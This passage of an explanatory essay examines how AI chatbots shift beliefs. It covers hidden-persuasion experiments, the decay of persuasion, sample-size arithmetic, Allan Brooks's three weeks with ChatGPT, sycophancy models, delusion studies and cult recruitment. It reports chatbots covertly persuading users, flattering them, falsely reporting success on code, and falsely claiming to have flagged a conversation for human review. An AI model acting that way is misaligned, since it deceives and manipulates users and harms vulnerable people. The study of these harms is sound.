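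A more promising explanation is that people can argue with a chatbot but not with autocomplete. Participants who had seen the British chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, those who received the strongest warning wrote longer and more argumentative replies. When autocomplete finishes a writer's own sentence, she may consider only whether the words fit, even if she knows that they favor one side.

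This explanation has some support, since autocomplete shifted people's views more than a list of arguments for the same side did, but that comparison did not involve warnings. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted, which is hard to explain if the effect depends on writing the biased words. The shopping chatbot is another problem for the explanation. It held an ordinary conversation and a warning still did little, perhaps because shoppers had no prior opinion of the books to defend. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by giving the same warning to people arguing with a chatbot and to people writing with an assistant, so it remains a conjecture.

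### Correcting by the right amount

Researchers can judge whether people have corrected by the right amount only if the task has right answers, as it did in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants classified invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy by checking whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave them advice that was consistently wrong about one type of sample, and so wrong about 20% of the time overall.

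The first experiment had 175 students. Those told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of the samples on which it was wrong, compared with 13% for those who had read beforehand that 20% of its recommendations were wrong. Yet when asked, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average, which was nearly correct. Either they had followed the AI despite knowing how unreliable it was, or they had worked this out too late to benefit.

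These participants had some insight into their own behaviour. Those who copied more of the AI's errors also tended to report following its advice more (a correlation of 0.58), whereas most of the autocomplete users denied any influence. This may be because each diagnosis was a separate decision made with the AI's answer in view, while an attitude can shift without any decision that the person could later remember.

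The warning also didn't stop people from using good advice, since students who had read about the AI's errors did no worse than the others on the samples where it was right. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes also reduced copying, and people who had read it made fewer of the AI's characteristic errors after its help ended. But in a third experiment, warned participants who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it. The warnings' partial success probably depended on the task, because anyone who looked carefully at a sample could see the answer.

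People who cannot check the answer may discount good advice along with bad. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed their chatbot to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists. Without a warning, participants' agreement with their misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, which added details about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Among people who had firmly believed the misconception, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% with the strongest one, so if the economists are right, the warning kept some of them from correcting a mistake.

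Orchinik and Rand are somewhat reassured that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally. But a person can keep trusting AI and still discount a sound argument in one conversation. Their experiments cannot show whether people did this, because most of the political questions have no agreed answer to judge the final attitudes against. For the same reason, the 6.3 points of movement that remained in the British experiment could be too much or too little.

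A warning may persuade the epidemiologist that D, her expected overshoot in Briggs's correction, is greater than zero, but it doesn't show her how large D is. Suppose a warning halves whatever effect her assistant has, so that by July she has moved from 50% to 65% instead of 80%. If the assistant had found evidence that justified 80%, she has missed half of what she should have learned. If it had only repeated her own guesses, she should still be at 50%, and half of the drift remains.

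## An eight-week field experiment on hidden AI persuasion

Belief drift would take weeks or months, and few experiments with AI have lasted that long. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes one that did. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups and gave them a chatbot to use for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an unmodified chatbot. The third group also had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

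Eight weeks of hidden AI persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), while the one open conversation moved them about ten times as far, by 0.36 SD. An SD measures how widely people's answers spread, which lets researchers compare effects across different attitude scales. On a two-option question about the policy, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

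If specialists' ratings of the additive hypothesis had an SD of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.034 SD would be less than one point, and a shift of 0.36 SD would be about seven. The epidemiologist's move from 50% to 80% would be 1.5 SD. She could not notice a change of less than one point in her own opinion, so only a comparison between large groups could reveal it.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument. Whether this should also reassure people who rely on AI at work depends on why the hidden persuasion had so little effect.

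### Why one open conversation moved people further

Everyone who had the open conversation heard the chatbot's arguments, but the hidden arguments reached only people who brought up the policy. The average shift of 0.034 SD from hidden persuasion therefore doesn't show how strongly it affected the people it reached. If one person in ten brought up the policy and nobody else's views changed, the average shift among those who did would be 0.34 SD, almost the same as after an open conversation. If everyone discussed the policy often, hidden persuasion was weak even when it reached people.

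Secrecy is a less likely reason for the small effect. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book when a chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used a search page, even though nothing told them which books were sponsored. Openness probably doesn't explain the other conversation's strong effect, since telling people about a chatbot's aim either weakens persuasion or, as in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, makes no detectable difference.

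An open conversation also has room for more arguments, which seems to matter a great deal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In conversations about British policy, the debaters moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a non-political chat. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

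Coaching helped the debaters only slightly. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their own past conversations, but the AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points. The gap vanished when the researchers slowed the AI to human writing speed and cut its messages from nearly 300 words to about 50. Those limits reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. A chatbot that has to argue its case within answers about other topics would probably have even less room for such claims.

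Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's feeling that they had learned a lot. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. People therefore can't rely on feeling well informed after a conversation to tell learning from drift.

People also seem to resist AI less than they resist each other. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, although a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

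Arguing with a model may not help if it only responds with more forceful arguments. MIT Sloan reports on a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check a model's advice on a business case by challenging it. The model defended its original answer more forcefully as they pushed harder. An epidemiologist who tests her assistant's reading of a trial by objecting to it could hear only more arguments for that reading, so she would do better to check the trial itself.

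### How long persuasion lasts

The open conversation came at the end of Kalla's experiment, so the final survey probably measured its effect before it had faded much. The effects of some hidden arguments would have had weeks to fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD in a month. That is still four times the effect of the hidden arguments, so fading can explain only part of the difference.

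Over longer periods, much less of the persuasive effect remains. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the study comparing AI with debaters and canvassers took another survey, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give far more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

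Fading limits how far small influences can add up. Suppose an assistant's arguments move a user by an amount a each month, and a fraction k of any shift survives from one month to the next. The total shift after many months approaches

a + ka + k²a + … = a / (1 − k)

If k is 0.4, roughly the one-month figure for GPT-4o, the limit is 1.67a. Two months of influence would produce 1.4a, or 84% of the limit. On this model, Kalla's hidden chatbot could have kept arguing for years and moved people by only about 0.04 SD.

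The model understates long-term drift because it assumes a constant loss of 60% a month, which would leave about 1% of an effect after five months. The later survey found about 15% remaining, usually after a longer gap, so part of the shift seems to last. If 15% of each month's shift were permanent, the hidden chatbot would add about 0.04 SD every year indefinitely. That is still slow, but an assistant that a user consulted about the same question every day could have a much larger effect. Nobody has measured this directly, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

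Whether a change in belief lasts doesn't show whether it was drift or learning, because people forget sound arguments as well as bad ones. A researcher who remembers a conclusion but not the evidence for it may also find the conclusion harder to revise when some of that evidence turns out to be wrong.

### The search for AI persuasion outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that strong results in studies have not carried over into politics. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of the spending, lost heavily and did worse in key races than polls had predicted. Effective late persuasion should have helped them do better than the polls. He says covert influence operations have fared no better. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report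 on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

The election results are weak evidence about conversations with AI, because an advertisement is a fixed message and a polling error of four points could easily hide a persuasion effect of one or two. Tadepalli's figures for campaign chatbots are more relevant. In one campaign, 1.7% of the voters it texted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted.

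Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Experiments usually remove that difficulty. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), for example, participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds, could talk to the chatbot for up to 500 seconds, and gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

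Lack of attention explains why a stranger's chatbot struggles to win votes, but this is less reassuring for people who use AI for their work. The epidemiologist asks her assistant about the additive every morning and reads its long answers carefully because she needs them. She gives it the attention that campaigns fail to get, on a question where it might mislead her. In that respect, her situation is closer to the laboratory experiments than to an election or to Kalla's hidden persuasion. Kalla's AI could persuade users only when they raised a particular topic, which many may seldom have done.

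### Shifts that an average can hide

Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy, and his chatbot argued against that view. People may already have heard the main arguments about an economic policy, and their friends and political party may support their position. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also found that people's convictions tended to stay near their starting point after repeated exposure to AI arguments. Someone who forms a technical belief with an assistant's help has no such prior view or social support. If the epidemiologist first hears of a new biomarker from her assistant, the assistant's description becomes her starting point. The shopping experiment, in which hidden promotion had a large effect, may be a better guide to such cases because few people would have had settled opinions about the books.

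The experiment also tested the opposite of sycophancy. Both the modified and unmodified chatbots may have been sycophantic on other subjects, but Kalla compared the groups with each other, so any influence common to both would cancel out. The 0.034 SD is the extra effect of a planted aim. The total effect of using a chatbot for eight weeks could be larger or smaller, because unmodified chatbots also have some influence. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that language models shifted people's opinions even without instructions to persuade.

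A small average shift can also include large shifts in a few people. If everyone in the hidden-persuasion group had moved by 0.034 SD, the change would hardly matter to anyone. The average would be the same if 3.4% had moved by a full SD and the rest had not moved at all. In a firm of 200, that would be about seven people, and the change could matter a good deal if one of them ran the safety team.

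The effects plausibly vary from person to person. The study that found stable convictions also found that some people were more susceptible than others. When Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories, the arguments against them produced more large individual changes. Averages are even less informative about the rare people whose beliefs go badly wrong over weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

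### Sample sizes and a firm of 200 people

An organisation could try to detect drift by running its own version of Kalla's experiment. It could give the assistant to half its staff, survey everyone later and compare the averages. It would need more people to detect a smaller shift.

Let d be the true difference between the groups in SDs, and n the number of people in each group. Chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary from one sample to another, with a standard error of √(2/n). By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference and should detect a real one 80% of the time. To meet both conditions, d has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the detection rate). Solving for n gives

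n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Because d is squared, an effect one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many people. A baseline survey reduces the number needed, since researchers can adjust for pre-existing differences between people. If earlier and later answers correlate at r, the required n is multiplied by 1 − r². The last column below assumes a correlation of 0.8, which is fairly high for a short attitude survey.

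| Average shift | People per group without a baseline | People per group with a baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one open conversation) | 120 | 44 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of hidden argument) | 13,600 | 4,900 |

By this arithmetic, even Kalla's experiment was too small to measure its main effect precisely. If its three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. A 95% confidence interval around 0.034 SD would then run from about −0.05 to 0.12 without a baseline, or from −0.02 to 0.09 with the baseline assumed in the table. The true average effect could well be zero, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36 SD.

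A firm of 200 could put 100 people in each group. With a good baseline, it would have a 99% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one after an open conversation, compared with 72% without a baseline. It would have about a 7% chance of detecting the hidden-persuasion effect, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. About 50 such firms would have to pool their results to reach the 4,900 people per group in the table.

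A survey that found no difference would therefore give the firm almost no information about small shifts. The firm would get that result 95% of the time if the assistant had no effect and 93% of the time if the effect were 0.034 SD. In practice, a shift would be even harder to detect, because people without the assistant may pick up its leanings from colleagues who have it. The difference between the groups would then shrink even though everyone's views had moved.

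Few firms would keep a useful tool from half their staff. If the firm gave all 200 employees the assistant and compared their answers before and after, it could reliably detect an average change of about 0.13 SD, assuming the same correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of answers. But without a comparison group, it could not separate the assistant's influence from the effects of news, new colleagues or a published trial.

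An average shift of 0.034 SD would rarely change a decision, so for most purposes a firm doesn't need to detect it. A large change in a few people is a greater risk, and may not show up in an average. To find such changes, the firm would need many dated judgements from each person and a way to check whether the changes were justified.

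## Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

A person's beliefs can change greatly within weeks. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, came to believe that he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. He had no history of mental illness and had not finished high school. He talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over 21 days. He asked it more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him each time.

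Brooks later gave the whole conversation to The New York Times, whose account also appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. He wrote 90,000 words in the conversation, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. His beliefs changed much faster and further than the epidemiologist's would, but he left a dated record of the change and tried several checks that she might try too.

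### From pi to code-breaking

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation turned to physics, and he said that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. In *Man vs. Machine*, Milton (2026) counted 36 messages between the first question about pi and a reply telling Brooks that he had "pierced the veil".

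Over the next few days, Brooks and ChatGPT worked out a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT wrote programs to test the theory on encryption and reported success even though they made little headway. Brooks could not read the code. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the Times, said it mixed the technical meanings of words with looser ones, which he considered a warning sign. Brooks therefore had evidence against the theory from early on, but he needed training to recognize it. The epidemiologist would spot such errors in her own field, but perhaps not in the statistics or chemistry she relies on her assistant to explain.

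After this supposed success, Brooks felt he had a duty to warn people. On 15 May he began sending messages that ChatGPT had drafted to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptographers across North America. He was soon spending more than ten hours a day on the conversation, eating little, and checking for surveillance vans before he went outside.

### Signals inside and outside the conversation

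Brooks had doubts throughout and kept looking for ways to settle them.

| When | Check or warning | Where it came from | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night of 6 May | He asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional | Inside | "Not even remotely crazy" |
| First days | He sent screenshots to four friends | Outside | They were enthusiastic |
| 13 May | He asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-play | Inside | It denied this at length |
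| From 15 May | He wrote to agencies and experts | Outside | One expert asked for proof, then stopped replying |
| Mid-May | He described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini | Outside | It replied that, if the theory worked, he would be a genius |
| Mid-May | His brother told him to snap out of it | Outside | He told ChatGPT, which explained why his brother was wrong |
| Before 24 May | Dozens of junior researchers ignored his message about aliens | Outside | He grew more doubtful |
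| 24 May | He put a neutral question to Gemini in a new chat | Outside | It put the chance that he was right near zero |

Most of the outside signals failed too. Brooks's friends were judging screenshots, so they had little to judge by except ChatGPT's own text. Gemini's first answer was conditional, but Brooks had asked a leading question and could take the answer as praise. His brother had seen Brooks himself as well as the theory, and his warning was right. But Brooks took the warning back to ChatGPT, accepted its reply, and afterwards played the theory down to his brother.

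Experts ignore most unsolicited letters, so their silence was at first only weak evidence against Brooks's result. But an agency that had received proof of broken encryption would probably have answered. Brooks had not decided beforehand what silence would mean, and when ChatGPT told him that nobody was replying because the findings were so serious, he believed it for a while. If he had written down on 15 May that he would stop unless an expert confirmed the result within a week, he would have had a reason to doubt ChatGPT's explanation.

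On 24 May, Brooks realised that his earlier questions to Gemini had been leading. This time he asked it hypothetically how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. He then spent about half an hour passing each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT wrote that the work was false.

The Times attributes Gemini's success to receiving the whole story in a single message, without the weeks of build-up. Its reporters tested this by giving Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the middle of the conversation, each with fewer than 20 messages of context. Both chatbots went along with the fantasy much as ChatGPT had. Switching to another company's model therefore didn't help when the new model was given part of the conversation. Brooks's first attempt with Gemini shows that starting without the conversation may not help either if the question reveals the answer the person hopes for. One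 man's experience cannot show how much of the final success came from the neutral question and how much from the doubts he already had. An outside-view audit would have to control both the context and the question.

### Fifty reassurances from one source

If ChatGPT would have reassured Brooks whether or not the theory worked, its 50 reassurances together had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they were not evidence either way. Someone who mistook them for 50 independent opinions, each 1.5 times as likely if the theory worked as if it didn't, would multiply the odds that it worked by 1.5⁵⁰, or about 600 million. Nobody knows how much weight Brooks gave them, but repeating the question could have helped only if the answers depended on whether the theory worked.

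Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, ran the company's own safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages from the conversation. According to Milton, the tools classed 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. Brooks could have noticed the praise, but unlike OpenAI, he had no tool for counting it and no normal conversation to compare it with. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler said OpenAI's classifiers could detect the excessive validation but weren't connected to the rest of its safety system.

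ChatGPT kept making false claims about itself after Brooks saw through the illusion. It repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no ability to do. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew this, but he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the feature. Brooks wrote to OpenAI himself, and the support staff mostly sent generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

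Suspecting flattery didn't change Brooks's mind either. About a week before the end, he teased ChatGPT for having become a "hype man". It cheerfully agreed, and he felt better for a while.

It is unclear how much of this the chatbot caused. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages for the Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and noted that Brooks was using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. Brooks said he had smoked for decades without trouble, and the therapist he saw from July did not think he had been psychotic. In November 2025 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. By March 2026 it had not filed a defence, so the court had tested none of these claims.

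### How a perfect reasoner can spiral

The simulations by Chandra and colleagues isolate the part that sycophancy could play by leaving out mania, cannabis and poor reasoning. Suppose a theory like Brooks's is false, and a user starts out 50% confident in it. She and the chatbot both know that any one fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring the theory if it is true, and a 2/5 chance if it is false. Each round has four steps.

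1. The user says either that the theory works or that it doesn't, choosing at random in proportion to her current confidence.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts.
3. In some rounds it is impartial and reports one of the two at random. In the others it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports what she has just said, inventing a fact if it has to.
4. She updates her confidence as if the chatbot were always impartial.

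Suppose she says that the theory works and hears a favourable fact. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (3/5) / (2/5) = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60%, so in the next round she is more likely to speak up for the theory and therefore more likely to hear support for it. A second favourable fact raises her confidence to 69%. Once she has heard 12 more favourable facts than unfavourable ones, her confidence passes 99%, Chandra and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophic spiral.

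The factor of 1.5 is right only for an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that is always sycophantic and can invent facts will support the theory whenever she does, so the correct factor is 1 and she should stay at 50%. In the simulations, half of the users who talked to such a chatbot became nearly certain of the falsehood.

A chatbot limited to true statements can still choose which of the two facts it has drawn to share. If the theory is false, each fact has a 40% chance of favouring it, so the probability that at least one of the two does is 1 − (3/5)² = 0.64. A user who speaks up for the theory will therefore hear a favourable fact 64% of the time.

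If the chatbot is sycophantic in a fraction π of rounds, the chance that she hears support for the false theory after endorsing it is

- 0.4 + 0.6π if the chatbot can invent facts
- 0.4 + 0.24π if it can report only true ones

Above 0.5, a user who keeps endorsing the theory will on average move further towards it. A chatbot that makes things up exceeds 0.5 when it is sycophantic in 17% of rounds, and a truthful one when it is sycophantic in 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that puts the rate of sycophancy in leading models at 50% to 70%. If that is roughly right, truthfulness alone would not have been enough to prevent the drift.

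Telling the user about sycophancy lets her update her odds by better factors. Suppose she knows that the chatbot is truthful but always sycophantic, and she has just endorsed the theory. The chatbot would give a favourable reply with probability 0.84 if the theory worked and 0.64 if it didn't, so a favourable reply should multiply her odds by only 1.31. An unfavourable reply means that the chatbot had nothing favourable it could truthfully report, so it should divide her odds by 2.25. Her beliefs will now tend towards the truth over time. But if the theory doesn't work, she still moves slightly the wrong way in 64% of the rounds in which she endorses it, and a long enough run of these can leave her certain of something false.

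In practice she has to work out the factors from the same replies, and constant agreement could mean that the chatbot is flattering her or that she is right. Chandra and colleagues found that informed users were more vulnerable to a truthful sycophant than to one that made things up. They suggest that selective truth is harder to detect statistically than invention.

However, the remaining danger for an informed user is small. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts at 50% and whose assumptions about the chatbot are correct will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. The rate was one in two for the uninformed user of the most sycophantic chatbot. A real user who has heard that chatbots flatter people is somewhere between these cases, because she knows about the tendency but not how much to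 adjust for it.

In the model, the user gets all evidence through the chatbot, so there is no equivalent of Brooks's brother or the unanswered letters. The simulated chatbot also responds only to what the user has just said, whereas a real one bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages, which turn out to matter.

### Influence in 19 people's transcripts

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, defined as an impossible or highly implausible idea. It labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as delusional. The researchers then estimated how much a delusional message from the user or the chatbot raised the odds of another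 from either of them, and how quickly that effect faded.

| Influence | Turns until half had faded | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.27 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.46 |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.48 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.52 | × 2.97 |

A delusional message from a user had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than one from the chatbot had on the user. The user's effect faded faster, though, and after about two turns the chatbot's was stronger. Half the effect of any one chatbot message was gone in less than a turn, but the chatbot's influence lasted because new delusional messages often arrived before the effect of the old ones had worn off.

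The chatbots' influence on their own later messages was the strongest on average. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, which fits the Times's finding that other models also played along when they joined Brooks's conversation in the middle. This pattern also suggests that a long conversation is a particularly bad place to ask for a reality check, because the chatbot bases its answer partly on its earlier endorsements. Opening a new chat may not remove them, since ChatGPT can draw on previous chats unless the user turns that feature off.

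A model in which the chatbots had no influence on the users fitted the messages significantly worse when Mehta and colleagues tried it. This supports a feedback loop but doesn't prove one, because they could observe only which messages came first. A user whose mania was worsening might have written more delusional messages whatever the chatbot replied. The labels were also rough. When the program marked a user's message as delusional, the majority of three human raters disagreed about a third of the time. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

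The selection of participants is a bigger limitation. Most of the transcripts came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and the rest came through media contacts. All 19 participants had suffered delusions, so their transcripts cannot show how common such delusions are or how often similar conversations leave people unharmed.

The same selection limits the evidence on recovery. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man named James was still convinced he had to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in the Times and recognised his own situation. CBS News describes another user who had spent six months on an AI project before he learned of Brooks from a television report. Like Brooks, both needed a signal from outside. But people who never realise anything is wrong don't join support groups or talk to reporters, so these stories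 are weak evidence of how often outside signals work.

### How common severe cases are

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 of them, or about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The chatbot had apparently worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the object of the patient's delusions in 21%. It rarely seemed to have triggered new symptoms. Of the 28 patients, 61% were having their first psychotic episode.

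The count probably misses many cases. According to an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. A patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots would not appear. Doctors in a Danish hospital system did not routinely ask either, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on a similar study there, told PsyPost that the records showed only "the tip of the iceberg". Brooks would not have been in the Vanderbilt count even if he had lived in Tennessee, because his therapist did not diagnose psychosis.

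The 28 cases could include people whom chatbots did not harm. Three raters judged the chatbot's role from doctors' notes, using a clinically unvalidated scale. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of an episode that would have happened anyway, a possibility that UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* also raises. Twenty-four of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. But many more people were using chatbots by then, so the timing is only weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible.

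Some clinicians have seen little of the problem. John Torous, a psychiatrist at a Boston hospital, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. His experience is compatible with the Vanderbilt figure of one case in 7,700, since at that rate a clinic with 1,000 patients would most likely see none.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides a different estimate, based on conversation records. The researchers, two of whom (out of four) worked at Claude's maker, Anthropic, had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or presented fabricated information as fact. In 0.048%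 (about one in 2,100), they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

Sharma and colleagues think the second figure is likely a lower bound, because people often act on bad advice without coming back to say so. They were also limited to examining one conversation at a time. A belief that moved slightly in each of 200 conversations might leave no sign in any of them, so the epidemiologist's drift from 50% to 80% would probably not be counted.

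Classification errors could push the figures the other way. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but by that standard, rating a moderate conversation as severe counts as a success. Even a few false alarms matter because these events are so rare. If the classifier wrongly found signs of a distorted belief in one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Santa Clara University notes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them, although these findings were not especially flattering.

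The two estimates are not directly comparable because one counts patients and the other counts conversations. If distorting conversations were spread evenly at a rate of 0.048%, someone who had 300 conversations a year would have about a 13% chance of at least one. If a few heavy users had most of them, which seems possible given Brooks's 300 hours, a much smaller share of people would be affected.

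Both estimates also depend on the models in use. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports on a test of three versions of ChatGPT. All three often gave inappropriate replies to psychotic messages, but GPT-5 did better than the free version. In 2026, researchers in New York and London had five models talk with a simulated delusional user and found that the risk differed between models, according to 404 Media. A rate measured on GPT-4o may therefore be too high or too low for a newer system.

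Sharma and colleagues also examined feedback that Claude users had submitted over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs received a thumbs-up more often than average. The users who leave ratings may not be typical. But if an organisation monitored its assistant by asking staff whether they found it helpful, its scores could rise as the problem got worse.

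## Unification Church workshops and the study of gradual indoctrination

In the 1970s, many parents in Britain and the United States feared that a few weeks of workshops could take over a young person's mind. They worried mainly about the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954 and whose followers the press called Moonies. Its young converts gave up careers to sell flowers in the street and agreed to marry strangers Moon had picked for them. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied how people joined, and reported in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) that about nine in ten workshop guests never joined.

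Barker's study followed everyone who attended a workshop, whatever they did afterwards, whereas most research on chatbot delusions started with people already in trouble.

### The steps from first contact to membership

A church member would usually start a friendly conversation with a stranger and invite them to a centre for a meal or a talk. The next stages were a weekend workshop of lectures, singing and discussion, a seven-day workshop, and a 21-day workshop. Scharff's *Autobiography of a Former Moonie* describes the process as a series of small commitments, followed by isolation and pressure at a workshop and an agreement to stay on. In California, recruiters often hid which church they belonged to until a guest was well into the process.

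Hosts never left guests alone and praised them constantly, according to a 1984 *Spectator* review of Barker's book. Someone in Liverpool told Barker she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". At Camp K in California, staff asked guests to recount their dreams before breakfast and then told them what the dreams really meant, as Barker (2018) recalls in *The Unification Church*. Guests who joined full-time had little time for anyone outside the church. In *Living Divine Principle*, Barker mentions working days of 16 hours or more, without pay or holidays.

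Barker lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and interviewed randomly chosen members, usually for eight hours or more. Her questionnaires covered 224 British members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend, according to the British Religion in Numbers archive. She also tracked more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. About 10% joined for more than a week, and about 4% were full-time members two years later.

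The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in the United States. In 1980 he reported on 104 guests who began a three-week sequence of workshops. Of these, 74 left after the first weekend, another 21 left later, and nine joined.

### Earlier research on stepwise change

The idea that small steps could remake a person's beliefs came largely from research on China, where Communist officials put prisoners and students through what they called thought reform. Small groups repeatedly studied doctrine, criticised one another and confessed. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton described interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through it. He listed eight features of such settings, including control over all communication and ready-made phrases that cut thinking short.

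Edgar Schein's *Coercive Persuasion*, also from 1961, divided the process into three stages. Captors "unfroze" a prisoner's beliefs by removing everyone who shared them, offered new beliefs through cellmates who had already reformed, and "refroze" those beliefs with approval. In earlier work on American prisoners of the Korean War, Schein had noticed that interrogators began with trivial demands and slowly increased them.

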